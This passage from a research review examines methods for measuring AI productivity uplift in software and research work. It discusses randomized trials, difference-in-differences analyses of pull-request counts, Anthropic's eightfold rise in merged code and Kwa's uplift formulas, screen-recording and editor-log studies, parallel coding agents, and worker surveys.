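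Colleagues also influence who uses AI. Murphy-Hill (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied Microsoft's introduction of two coding agents in early 2026 and concluded that visible use by peers should be central to how companies roll out such tools. In a trial, seeing teammates use an agent would tempt people in the control group to use one too.

### Learning and the productivity J-curve

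A trial can avoid all of these problems and still end too early. People need time to learn which work to give an agent, how to describe it and how carefully to check the result. Suppose a new tool lowers a team's output by 10% in the first month, makes no difference in the second, and raises output by 30% from the third month on. A two-month trial would measure an average loss of 5%. A six-month trial would measure an average gain of 18%, which is below the lasting gain of 30%.

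*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) describes a similar pattern in economic statistics. To benefit from a technology with many uses, such as computing, companies must also invest in training, new procedures and other things that don't appear fully in their accounts. At first, the statistics count the labour that goes into these investments but not what it creates, so they understate productivity growth. Later, they overstate it, because they count the goods and services that the investments help produce but leave out the investments themselves. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then rises, like a J.

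The same could happen to a researcher who normally produces 40 units of work in a 40-hour week. When she gets a coding agent, she spends 8 hours a week writing instructions and automatic tests for it. In the other 32 hours she works 10% faster and produces 35.2 units, so her measured output falls by 12%. A year later, she spends only an hour a week maintaining the instructions and works 50% faster in the other 39. She now produces 58.5 units, a rise of 46%. Neither measurement alone captures both the time she initially spent on the instructions and tests and the later gain from them.

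There is little direct evidence of such a dip with AI tools. Cui and colleagues compared Copilot's effect in a developer's first three months of use with its later effect. When they compared adopters with non-adopters, the gain in pull requests appeared to grow from 2% to 11%. But the estimates that used only random assignment were 32% in both periods, and were too uncertain to rule out a large rise or fall. In the trial by Dillon and colleagues, workers spent less time on email from the first month, and the reduction lasted. But learning to have AI summarize email is probably much easier than reorganizing research around agents.

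Evidence on hours of experience is also limited. Only one developer in Becker and colleagues' trial had used Cursor for more than 50 hours, and that developer was faster with AI. This fits Willison's view that the others were still learning to use the tool, but that developer may also have been unusually capable, and both liked Cursor and used it well.

A newer experiment, described in *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development* (Bennett, 2026), could provide better evidence. Bennett plans to measure participants' skill with AI and five other kinds of expertise or ability beforehand, then test whether AI helps people more if they have more of each. Because the experiment will assign AI access but not skill, a positive result would not prove that practice causes larger gains. Researchers would have to randomize training or the date on which people start using AI to show that.

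### Four explanations for a growing effect

Suppose a company finds that AI raised its developers' output by 10% in January and by 56% in July. There are at least four possible explanations:

- **People learned to use AI better.** The same people now get more out of the same model.
- **The models improved.** Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, estimate that autocomplete raised the number of code changes developers saved by 40%, and that the cumulative increase reached 140% with interactive agents and 180% with autonomous ones. But people who had moved on to agents had also had more time to learn. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), which follows a software company trying to double its output, has a similar problem, because the company's records don't show which model each developer used.
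- **Different people were using AI.** Early adopters may gain more or less than those who start later. At Microsoft, 82% of developers who had joined more recently eventually adopted Copilot, compared with 72% of longer-serving ones.
- **People got worse at working without AI.** If a task takes 60 minutes without AI and 40 with it, the speed uplift is 1.5. If people then get out of practice and need 80 minutes without AI, uplift rises to 2, although they are no faster with AI than before.

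A company could separate these by randomizing when people start. It might give AI to a random half of its developers in January and to the other half in July. In July, it could also assign half of each group to the new model and half to the old one. Suppose average output, with 100 as the level without AI, is as follows:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Started in July | 110 | 132 |
| Started in January | 130 | 156 |

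Six months of experience raises output by about 18% with either model (130/110 and 156/132), while the new model raises it by 20% at either level of experience. Together, these two effects account for the whole rise from 110 to 156. Because early starters are chosen at random, differences between early and late adopters do not distort the comparison. Paskov and colleagues report one interviewee's view that researchers underuse staggered rollouts like this one. Such rollouts can be cheap, since companies often can't give everyone a new tool at once.

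The table doesn't show whether people's unaided skills fade, because everyone in it is using AI. To measure this, the company could give both groups a short test without AI just before the second group starts. If the January group did worse, six months with AI probably weakened its unaided skills, or at least slowed their growth.

*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Gálvez and Lombardi, 2026) used a short version of this design. 1,174 adults did a business task with or without AI, then everyone did a follow-up without it. Gálvez and Lombardi conclude that AI narrowed the productivity gap between more and less educated people on the initial task, but that underlying differences in skill still affected how well people worked without it. One session is too short for skills to fade, so a company that wants to measure skill loss would need to repeat the test over months.

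## Counts of code output and comparisons before and after adoption

Few companies will make half of their programmers work without AI for months, but nearly all keep records of the code their programmers write. These records often go back to before AI tools were common, and counting what is in them takes very little effort. But the counts may not track useful work, and output may have risen for reasons other than AI.

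### What the counts record

Programmers save their work in *commits*, which are sets of changes with a short description. One or more commits make up a pull request. Analysts count commits, pull requests or added lines of code.

Counts of code output were poor measures of productivity even before AI. A programmer who replaces 300 lines with 40 better ones has added only 40 lines, and one who spends a week hunting for a one-character mistake produces a single tiny pull request. But people had to type every line, so the counts were loosely tied to effort. In *Conceptual integrity and counting lines of code*, Willison (2026) argues that line counts can sometimes be a useful sign of productivity with coding agents, because programmers used to face a hard limit on how much code they could write. That is a fair reason to take a very large rise in line counts seriously, but the rise doesn't show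 how much more useful work people are doing.

AI weakens the link between code counts and effort. It may write more lines for the same job, with extra comments, checks and tests. The number of pull requests may fall because an agent combines work that a person would have submitted as three, or rise because a developer with a target to meet splits one into three. AI also makes it easy to write code that somebody runs once and throws away.

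The choice of which code to count can therefore change the result. Anthropic attributes more than 80% of the lines of code it merged in May 2026 to Claude, while its leaders' estimate of 90% or more includes scripts and experimental code. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* concluded that an earlier version of the 90% claim held for some teams but not for the whole company. Redwood Research guessed that even if the 90% figure were true, it would probably make engineers less than twice as productive, because so much of the easily produced code has very little value.

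Commits on GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software, also rose, from about a billion in all of 2025 to 275 million a week by mid-2026, about 14 times the earlier rate. This increase alone doesn't show that programmers were getting 14 times as much done.

The number of merged pull requests also depends on the reviewers. It understates what people have written if finished code is waiting for review, and if reviewers approve changes without reading them, it overstates how much sound work people have finished.

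### Comparing changes instead of levels

Suppose a company's AI adopters go from 20 pull requests a month to 30, while colleagues who don't adopt go from 10 to 12. The adopters' output rose by 50%, but some of that would probably have happened anyway, since their colleagues' output rose too. After adoption, the adopters produce 2.5 times as much as their colleagues, but they already produced twice as much before. A *difference-in-differences* analysis avoids both mistakes by comparing the two changes:

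effect = (30/20) / (12/10) = 1.5 / 1.2 = 1.25

AI therefore raised output by 25%. Analysts usually work with logarithms and would report the effect as ln 1.5 − ln 1.2 ≈ 0.22 *log points*. This is the same result, since e^0.22 ≈ 1.25.

The calculation relies on the *parallel-trends assumption* that, without AI, the adopters' output would have grown at the same rate as their colleagues'. The groups can start at different levels, but analysts have to decide whether to measure growth in absolute or percentage terms. If they assume that each group's monthly output would have risen by two pull requests, rather than by 20%, the adopters would have reached 22 without AI, and the estimated effect would be 36%.

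An *event study* offers a partial check on whether a comparison group shows what adopters would have done without AI. Analysts count months from the date each person adopted AI, then estimate the effect separately for every month before and after. The estimates for the months before adoption should be close to zero. If adopters' output was already growing faster than the comparison group's, the comparison is unfair. An event study can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of something else that changes in the same month. For example, if a developer moves to a new project and starts using a coding agent on the first day, a rise in output caused by the new project would look like an effect of AI.

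Another problem arises when people adopt at different times, because a simple analysis partly uses early adopters as the comparison group for later ones. Suppose AI raises output by 10% at first and by 30% after a few months. While a new adopter gains 10%, an earlier adopter's output rises by 18% (1.30/1.10), so AI would seem to have made the new adopter less productive. Newer methods compare adopters only with people who have not yet adopted. In one of them, *imputation*, analysts use the months without AI to estimate each person's usual output and the change everybody shared each month. They then predict what adopters would have produced without AI and compare that with their actual output.

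### A company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* applies these methods to a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling the number of pull requests engineers merged per month within a year. The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, and logs of when each developer used Cursor or Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

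The company reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers submitted 21.2 pull requests a month on average in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The estimated effect of adopting AI is much smaller, and it depends on the method:

| Comparison | Effect on monthly pull requests per developer, in log points | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer before and after adoption, allowing for one company-wide shift after the target | +0.354 | 42% |
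| The same, allowing for a company-wide shift in every month | +0.201 | 22% |
| Only developers who have not yet adopted as the comparison group (Callaway–Sant'Anna method) | +0.162 | 18%, but could be zero |
| Only developers who have not yet adopted as the comparison group (imputation) | +0.132 | 14%, but could be zero |

The researchers give a range of +0.13 to +0.35, averaged over all the months in which people used AI, and the effect seems to grow. The paper's main estimate is a 46% gain at the level of use in April 2026, and its event study shows output doubling after nine months. But the event study does not adjust for a separate company-wide shift in each month, so the doubling may include growth that adopters shared with everyone else. Developers who write more code also record more AI use, which would make output seem to grow with use even if AI had no effect.

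The researchers suspect that the two lowest estimates are too low, because those methods treat a steep company-wide rise in early 2026 as unrelated to AI. This is plausible, since 36 of the 113 developers who never appeared in the usage logs had submitted pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written, so some of the comparison group was using AI too. Counting these developers as adopters, and correcting some adoption dates, raised the highest estimate in the table from +0.354 to +0.410. But other causes could have raised everybody's output in early 2026, and this design can't separate their effects from AI's.

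A public target gives people a reason to inflate the count, so the researchers looked for signs of inflation. Splitting work would have made pull requests smaller, but the median grew from 35 lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. The paper estimates that, at April 2026 levels of AI use, developers submitted 2.6 times as many bug fixes and 2.1 times as many new features, compared with 1.8 times as many pull requests of all kinds. They were active on about one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain. These results are fairly good evidence against splitting, but weaker evidence that each pull request held as much work as before, because wordier code would also make pull requests longer.

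Much of the burden fell on reviewers. The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests with only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI rose from 19% to 84%. A pull request merged in April 2026 had probably received less human scrutiny than one merged in early 2025, although both count equally in the output total.

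Pull requests labelled as AI-written also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than the same authors' other pull requests of similar size. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose only 1.7-fold.

The researchers stress that developers chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it, so they are more confident that AI raised output than they are about how much. They also regard the company as a favourable case, since it set no limit on AI spending and had many new projects. Adoption raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022. In older ones, the increase was only 12%, which could be due to chance.

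### Cursor in open-source projects

Some of the same researchers had earlier used this design on public projects and found a temporary gain. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, with 1,380 that did not. The researchers dated adoption from the first Cursor settings file in a project's public history. For each adopter, they picked projects in the same programming language whose recent activity suggested a similar chance of adopting.

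After adoption, projects added 29% more lines of code per month on average, with a 95% interval of roughly 4% to 58%. Commits rose by 3%, which could easily be chance. Lines added rose three- to fivefold in the first month, but the increase was gone after two months, so a comparison covering only the first month would have greatly overstated the lasting effect.

Two other changes lasted. Warnings from a program that scans code for likely faults rose by 30%, and a measure of how hard the code is to understand rose by 42%. Larger programs have more of both, and once He and colleagues allowed for size, the rise in complexity shrank to about 9% and the rise in warnings disappeared. Complexity may slow later work, but they estimate that it would have to roughly triple to cancel the gain from Cursor, so they doubt that complexity alone explains why the gain faded.

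They think many developers probably gave up on Cursor. A settings file shows that somebody tried the tool, but not that anyone kept using it. In months when developers were still editing the file, the gain was still visible. The company's logs recorded use month by month, and its developers had newer models, unlimited budgets and a target to meet. The two results are therefore compatible. In both studies, many of the comparison developers probably used some AI, so neither study measures the gain over working without AI.

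### A weaker comparison

The reliability of a difference-in-differences estimate depends on how the groups are chosen. In *Intuition to Evidence*, Kumar, Khare and colleagues (2025) studied 300 engineers at their own company, which had built the AI tool they were evaluating. They compared the 30 engineers who used the tool most with the 30 who used it least. The amount of code shipped by the heaviest users rose 61%, from 168,676 lines to 272,191, while the amount shipped by the lightest users fell 11%, from 253,332 to 224,282. Kumar and colleagues call the difference of 73 percentage points a robust effect of the tool.

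That conclusion is too strong, because the paper grouped engineers by how much they used the tool after it arrived. An engineer with a lot of code to write that quarter will use a coding tool often and ship a lot of code, while one who has moved to planning will do neither, so a gap would appear even if the tool were useless. The lightest users had also shipped 50% more code at the start, although the paper describes the groups as matched on earlier productivity. If some of them had just had an unusually busy period, their output would have fallen anyway.

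The same paper reports that the time to complete a pull request fell by 34% from one half-year to the next. This comparison has no control group, and the company's AI reviewer was already in use in the earlier period.

### Anthropic's eightfold rise

Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code is also a plain before-and-after comparison. Its main strength is the long record before the rise. Lines merged per engineer per day were constant from 2021 to 2024, began to climb in 2025 when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026. Like the flat months in an event study, the flat years make it unlikely that the rise merely continues an older trend. Anthropic adds that it doesn't reward people for writing more lines.

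Anthropic's report gives the baseline for the eightfold increase as 2024 in one place and 2021–2025 in another, which matters because output had already risen in 2025. The report refers to the "typical engineer", but Kwa points out that the figure is an average over everyone who contributed code in the previous twelve months. If nine contributors in ten wrote no more than before and the tenth wrote 71 times as much, the average would still be eight times as high.

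Some of the new code is also work that nobody would have done by hand. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. The fixes were useful, but you can't tell from a count of lines whether they were worth four years of an engineer's time.

### From eight times the code to researcher uplift

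Kwa tries to work out what the eightfold rise implies for researcher uplift. He assumes that researchers spent half of their time coding before AI, that AI helps with nothing else, and that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. If M is the factor by which code output rose and β is the old share of time spent coding, the Cobb-Douglas formula gives

U = M^β = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.83

Cobb-Douglas fixes σ, the elasticity of substitution, at 1. With other values, code output can rise by more or less than coding speed, *g*. Kwa shows that the three are related by M = g^σ / U^(σ−1). Setting M to 8 gives:

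| σ | Implied speed-up in coding | Implied share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07 |

If researchers write eight times as much code, the estimated uplift changes little with how well code substitutes for other work (σ). If code is a poor substitute, they would write that much only if coding had become extremely fast, which would also leave them far more time for everything else. If code is a good substitute, a smaller speed-up is enough, because they would spend nearly all their time coding. Uplift is much less certain if we know only that coding is eight times as fast, since it would be 2.2 at σ = 0.5 and 4.5 at σ = 2. For this reason, Kwa prefers measures of code output to measures of coding speed.

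The estimate's stability is partly luck, because σ has almost no effect in Kwa's formulas when M is close to e², or about 7.4. If Anthropic's engineers had merged 20 times as much code, raising σ from 0.5 to 2 would have increased the estimate from 3.4 to 6.0.

The estimate is also much more sensitive to β, the share of their time researchers spent coding before AI. If β is 30%, uplift is 8^0.3 ≈ 1.9, and if it is 70%, uplift is about 4.3. Kwa used 50%, roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, and he is very unsure of it. A company could estimate β better by checking how its researchers spent their time in 2024.

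### Wordiness and other objections

The weakest part of the inference is the assumption that all lines of code are equally valuable. When Kwa instead assumes that AI speeds up low-stakes code far more than high-stakes code, the estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7.

Wordier code lowers the uplift estimate further. In Becker and colleagues' trial, the ten developers whose tasks allow a comparison added about 1.83 times as many lines when they could use AI (95% interval 1.22 to 2.57). If Anthropic's code has become wordier by the same factor, its engineers produce only 8/1.83 ≈ 4.4 times as much code as before, after adjusting for wordiness. The simple formula then gives an uplift of 4.4^0.5 ≈ 2.1, and Kwa's model with two kinds of code gives 1.84 to 2.08.

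Kwa calls the 1.83 figure sketchy. It comes from a few people using early-2025 tools, and some of the extra lines may have been useful tests. With the simple formula, the ends of its interval give uplifts of about 2.6 and 1.8. A company could measure wordiness directly by having a model strip every needless line from samples of old and new code, then comparing how much each sample shrinks.

Kwa also argues that wordiness explains less than half of the rise. Code per person was 2.5 times the baseline in late 2025, 5.8 times in early 2026 and 8 times in the second quarter. AI already wrote most of the code in late 2025, and newer models do not seem much wordier, so the later growth should mostly be real. The argument is reasonable, though Kwa concedes that code could become more bloated once people no longer have time to read it.

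Nate Rush, who co-wrote the METR trial, thinks an uplift of 2 is plausible but objects to inferring so much from a single metric. Rush guesses that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, real code output has risen only about 2.5-fold. Under Kwa's simple formula, that gives an uplift of about 1.6. Rush also worries about which people the average covers, because if much of the new code comes from staff who build products, the figure is weaker evidence about research.

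The inference also depends on researchers dividing their time sensibly. Kwa takes the large increase in new code as a sign that more code is valuable to them, but the count is also consistent with researchers writing too much code.

Accounting for other omissions raises the estimate. If AI also makes work other than coding 1.3 times as fast, the estimate rises from 2.83 to 3.22. Kwa's overall guess is about 2.5. The eightfold figure is good evidence that something large changed at Anthropic, but whether uplift is above 2 depends on how wordy the code is, the value of the extra code and the share of time spent coding before adoption, none of which the count measures.

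### Better counts

Companies could improve on raw totals with records they already have. For example, they could count only lines of code that are still in the project after 90 days. This excludes throwaway code and quick rewrites, which matters because earlier research cited in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* found that agent-written code changes more after it is merged. But useless code can survive if nobody deletes it, and the count can miss research scripts that were useful but needed only for an afternoon.

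A *revert* undoes an earlier change, which shows that merged work turned out to be a mistake. At the company with the doubling target, the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. That is reassuring, but many small, safe changes could lower the share even if people made more serious mistakes than before.

The researchers also checked whether more bug fixes followed AI-labelled pull requests. Within a week of merging one, authors were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after merging their other pull requests. They were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, so they seem to have been more active in general rather than busy repairing AI's mistakes. The researchers could not tell from the data whether a fix concerned the same code.

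Counting defects that reach users would be a more direct measure if engineers traced each one to the change that caused it. But defects can take months to appear, and AI also helps people find them. When Anthropic ran its automated reviewer over old changes, it caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's chat website. A team that starts using such a tool may record more defects even as its code improves.

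Since review is often the bottleneck, companies could also track accepted work per hour of human review. Suppose a team used to merge 100 pull requests a month with 50 hours of review, and now merges 300 with 120 hours. Its output has tripled, but the number of pull requests merged per hour of review has risen only from 2 to 2.5. To keep verbose code and split pull requests from inflating the ratio, the team could weight each pull request by the effort it represents. Epoch AI does this by having models estimate how long an engineer would have needed without AI. The ratio also rises when reviewers approve code without reading it, so it is only informative alongside a count of defects.

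## Screen recordings and activity logs

Screen recordings and the logs that code editors keep automatically show how people spent their time on a task. Suppose a task takes an hour with or without AI. The developer using AI might have spent 20 minutes waiting for the agent, which a faster model would fix, or 20 minutes correcting its mistakes, which would require a more reliable model. The total time is the same in both cases, but recordings and logs can help to tell them apart.

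### From video to data

Becker and colleagues hired people who could program to label 128 of the screen recordings from their early-2025 trial. The labeled recordings covered 143 hours, or 29% of the time developers spent on their tasks.

The labellers chose from 27 activities, such as reading code, running tests, writing a prompt and waiting for AI to respond, and timed each one to within about ten seconds. A scheme like this needs rules for mixed activities. Programmers constantly switch between reading and writing code, so labellers counted a stretch as writing if writing took up more than half of it. Tidying up AI-written code had its own label, because counting it as ordinary coding would have hidden work that using AI creates.

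Two people may label the same video differently. A common measure of how well they agree is Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

α is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If two labellers disagree on 15% of segments and would disagree on 75% by chance, α is 1 − 0.15/0.75 = 0.8. Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (*Beyond the Prompt*, 2026) recorded ten experienced developers using a coding agent and sorted their time into 14 activities. Two researchers independently labelled a fifth of the video, reached an α of 0.80, and split the rest between them. METR instead checked one in ten of its labellers' submissions and paid a bonus for accurate timing. It didn't publish an agreement figure, so it is hard to tell how much its results depend on who did the labelling.

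AI models could greatly reduce the human work of labelling. Qiao and colleagues had three models label the 380 prompts that developers wrote, and accepted a label if at least two models chose it. People still labelled the video. Models may agree because they make the same mistake, so researchers should compare a sample of the models' labels with a person's.

The last step is to compare the time spent on each activity with and without AI, preferably in minutes as well as percentages. Suppose a developer writes code for 50 minutes of a 100-minute task. With AI, a similar task takes her 119 minutes, and she again writes code for 50 of them. Coding falls from 50% of her time to 42%, although she spends just as long on it.

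### Checking that happens later

An earlier scheme dates from when GitHub Copilot only suggested code as people typed. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022) gave 21 programmers a coding task with a 20-minute limit, and they took about 12 minutes on average. Immediately afterwards, they watched their own recordings and labelled each segment with one of 12 activities. Some activities were mental, such as thinking about what to write next, which an outside observer could only have guessed at. However, people who label their own recordings may each interpret the labels differently.

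Checking suggestions took up 22.4% of the average session, more than any other activity, while writing new code took 14%. Activities specific to Copilot, including checking, waiting, writing prompts and editing suggestions, took up 51.5% in total. Nobody worked without Copilot, so these figures don't show whether those activities took more or less time than the work they replaced.

The labels also showed that simpler logs can understate checking time. Copilot's log recorded when a suggestion appeared and when the programmer accepted it. The gap between those times is the obvious measure of checking time, but programmers sometimes accepted a suggestion before checking it, perhaps to see the next few lines. For those suggestions, counting the later checks raised the average checking time from 3.3 seconds to 15.2. This problem is probably worse with coding agents, because people may not read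 the code until hours after the agent writes it.

### Where the time went in METR's trial

Becker and colleagues excluded recordings that showed cheating, had long broken stretches, or differed in length by more than 20% from the time the developer reported. That left 84 hours in 74 recordings, 44 of them with AI allowed. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for or reading information. Instead, they wrote prompts, waited for AI and reviewed its output, and they were idle somewhat more. Waiting took about 4% of their time, and reviewing and cleaning up AI's output took about 9%.

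Waiting therefore explains little of the slowdown. If a task takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, waiting takes up about 5 of those 119 minutes (4%), so the task would still take about 114 minutes with an AI that responded instantly. If the reviewing and cleaning were removed too, everything else, including prompting and idle time, would take about 104 minutes, which is still slightly longer than the task took without AI.

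The 4% may be too low. One developer said he spent time on Twitter while AI was generating code, and a labeller could have counted that as unrelated activity. METR also labelled short recordings first so that it could finish more of them, which skewed the sample towards short recordings. If AI sometimes wasted hours, the recordings that would best show this were the least likely to be labelled. Developers often didn't record small changes after code review, so the recordings also miss some of the time spent fixing code.

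### Two years of editor logs

Editor logs contain much less detail than labelled video, but they can cover hundreds of people for years. Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving with AI*, analysed 151.9 million events from 800 users of JetBrains code editors between October 2022 and October 2024. Half had adopted the company's AI assistant by April 2024, and the other half never used it. The table gives the average monthly change in each count.

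| Monthly count per user | AI users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|
| Characters typed | +587 | +75 |
| Deletions | +102 | +7.6 |
| Pastes from outside the editor | +1 | +0.4 |
| Returns to the editor from another window | +6.4 | −7.6 |
| Debugging sessions | No clear trend | −0.46 |

After two years, AI users typed about 14,000 more characters a month than at the start. They also deleted more and switched windows more often. Sergeyuk and colleagues conclude that AI redistributes effort instead of simply reducing it.

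That is plausible, but the selection criteria for the two groups could have produced some of the difference. AI users had to use the assistant in every month from April to October 2024, so all of them were active throughout that period. Non-users only had to be active in the first and last months of the study, so some may have barely programmed in between. This alone could make activity seem to grow faster among AI users. Some "non-users" probably used ChatGPT or another tool that the logs didn't cover.

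The paper also reports a survey of 62 developers, 82% of whom said AI had made them more productive. About half had noticed no change in how often they edited code or switched between tasks. Sergeyuk and colleagues attribute the mismatch between the survey and the logs to people's limited ability to judge their own work. But the survey respondents were not the developers whose activity was logged, so their answers may have been accurate.

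METR's trial has better evidence on this point because METR recorded and questioned the same people. Their self-reported hours matched the recordings, so their mistaken belief that AI had sped them up apparently came from misjudging how long the tasks would have taken without AI.

Surveys can explain events that a log leaves ambiguous. *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026) logged developers' responses to 229 offers of help from an AI assistant over five days, classified each response as engaging with the offer, dismissing it or ignoring it, and surveyed the developers afterwards. An ignored offer looks the same in the log whether the developer read it and decided against it or never noticed it.

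The JetBrains data end before coding agents became common. A developer who leaves most of the writing to an agent may type very little in her editor while producing more code than before, so typing counts are no longer even a rough measure of her output.

### One person and three agents

Timing a task, already difficult in METR's follow-up trial, gets harder still when people run several agents at once. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, interviewed 14 researchers and developers who regularly worked this way, and eight of them typically ran three sessions. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding-agent sessions, an agent worked for an average of 6.3 minutes after each request to write code. A short session with three agents might look like this:

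| Minutes | Developer | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | Instructs A | – | – | – |
| 2–4 | Instructs B | Works | – | – |
| 4–6 | Instructs C | Works | Works | – |
| 6–8 | Reads the news | Works | Stuck on a question | Works |
| 8–12 | Reviews A's code | Finished | Stuck | Works |
| 12–13 | Answers B | – | Stuck | Finished |
| 13–17 | Reviews C's code | – | Works | – |
| 17–19 | Reads the news | – | Works | – |
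| 19–23 | Reviews B's code | – | Finished | – |

Suppose a researcher uses AI on three overlapping tasks that would each have taken her 20 minutes by hand, or an hour in total. She finishes all three in 23 minutes, a speed uplift of 2.6. Counting only the 19 minutes she spent working on them gives an uplift of 3.2. Measured from the first instruction to the end of the review, the tasks took 12, 21 and 13 minutes. An analyst who adds these up gets 46 minutes and an uplift of 1.3, because the sum counts most of the session two or three times.

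The figure of 2.6 is right for this session. It would be 3.2 if she had spent the other four minutes on equally useful work instead of the news. The different clocks answer different questions:

| Clock | In this session | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time for each task | 12, 21 and 13 minutes | How soon can somebody else use the result? |
| Length of the session | 23 minutes | How much can she finish in a day? |
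| Active time | 19 minutes | How much human work do the tasks need? |
| Agents' working time | 20 minutes | How much AI work do they need? |
| Attention | Unknown | How many agents can she supervise properly? |

Task B took a minute longer than it would have by hand, though it needed only seven minutes of her time. The agent was stuck for another seven minutes because she hadn't answered its question. Long and colleagues' interviewees often missed such questions, and one described this as wasting his agent's time. Researchers could measure the time lost this way with a log that records when each agent is working, stuck or finished, on the same clock as the person's own activity.

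A count of agents can also greatly exaggerate how much work happens in parallel. In the example, at least two of the three agents worked at the same time for only 4 of the 23 minutes. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) measures something similar for agents that delegate to sub-agents. Its *overlap fraction* is the share of a run in which at least two sub-agents are active. OpenAI's Codex often created several sub-agents without running any of them at the same time.

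Attention is the hardest of these to measure. While the developer reviews A's code, she may be wondering about B, and when she returns to B, she has to remember what she asked for. One of Long and colleagues' interviewees could not recall what he had told the agent in another window. Attention may also be the limiting factor in output. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 140 of 202 developers agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with the code that agents write.

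Long and colleagues tested a tool that helps people plan parallel tasks and shows which agents need their attention. In short exercises, 16 developers completed tasks at a 63% higher rate with the tool than without it. This suggests that people had been losing a lot of time to coordination, though the experiment can't separate the effects of better planning from those of better monitoring. The developers did not feel significantly more in control of the agents' work.

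### What the records miss

Thinking leaves almost no trace in screen recordings or activity logs. METR's labellers had a label for developers who appeared to be thinking, but a still screen looks much the same whether someone is solving a problem or daydreaming. This limitation matters more for research than for fixing bugs, because a researcher may spend an afternoon deciding which experiment is worth running.

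Qiao and colleagues warn that the time developers seem to spend watching an agent may overstate their attention, because a window can be open without anyone reading it. More watching also doesn't necessarily mean more output. One developer watched the agent for 38% of the session and passed 31 of 136 tests, while another watched for 12% and passed 112. The second developer admitted to not understanding the resulting code at all.

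Being recorded can keep people from getting distracted, as it did for one participant in METR's trial. If people normally get distracted while an agent runs but don't when somebody may watch the video, a recorded trial will make AI look more useful than it is in everyday work.

Editor logs also miss meetings, conversations, reading on paper and anything done in another program. Sergeyuk and colleagues cite an earlier study in which developers spent only 25% of their time in their editor. Editor logs therefore can't show whether time saved on coding went into better research or more meetings.

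Recordings can capture private messages, passwords and unreleased research. METR promised not to show its videos to people outside the organization, and JetBrains supplied anonymous logs but doesn't let the researchers release the raw data. These protections make people more willing to take part, but they prevent outsiders from checking the labels. Anonymous logs are also hard to match with the same people's survey answers. A company could delete each video after labelling it and keep only the activities and times, but nobody could then correct a mistaken label.

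## Estimates of how long the work would have taken without AI

Logs and recordings can show how long someone worked with AI, but not how long the work would have taken without it. If nobody does comparable work without AI, researchers have to estimate that time. Some have asked workers for an estimate, and others have used AI models to produce one from a record of the work. Both methods are cheap, and neither requires anyone to give up AI. So far they have mostly produced higher estimates of uplift than trials have, partly because most of the trials tested older tools.

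### Asking workers

From February to April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and PhD students. Respondents had been programming for 12 years on average, but had used coding agents for only seven months. The median respondent reported a speed gain of 3x. The median answers to three questions about value were between 1.4x and 2x.

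To measure speed, METR asked respondents how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI. To measure value, it asked how many months they would have needed to deliver work as valuable as last month's without AI. It also asked what fraction of their work's value they would have produced without AI, and how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them.

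A respondent could give different answers to these questions without making any mistake. Take the researcher from earlier, who splits her time between analysis and code, and codes four times as fast with AI:

| Question | Her correct answer | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| How much longer would your tasks take without AI, if "your tasks" means the ones you would have done anyway? | 1.6 times as long | 1.6 |
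| The same, if "your tasks" means the ones you do now? | 2.5 times as long | 2.5 |
| How long would you need to match last month's value without AI? | Two months | 2 |
| What fraction of the value would you have produced without AI? | Half | 2 |
| How many copies of you would replace you? | Two, or more if they lose time coordinating | 2 or more |

The first two rows are both reasonable readings of a question about speed. METR suspects that Anthropic staff answer such survey questions with their current tasks in mind, which gives the highest number.

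The wording of the questions also affected the answers. Answers to the question about months and the question about the fraction of value should imply the same uplift, but METR was surprised to find a meaningful gap between them. One possible reason is that large gains sound less believable as fractions. Someone who thinks AI makes her ten times as productive would have to say that she'd have produced only 10% of her work without it.

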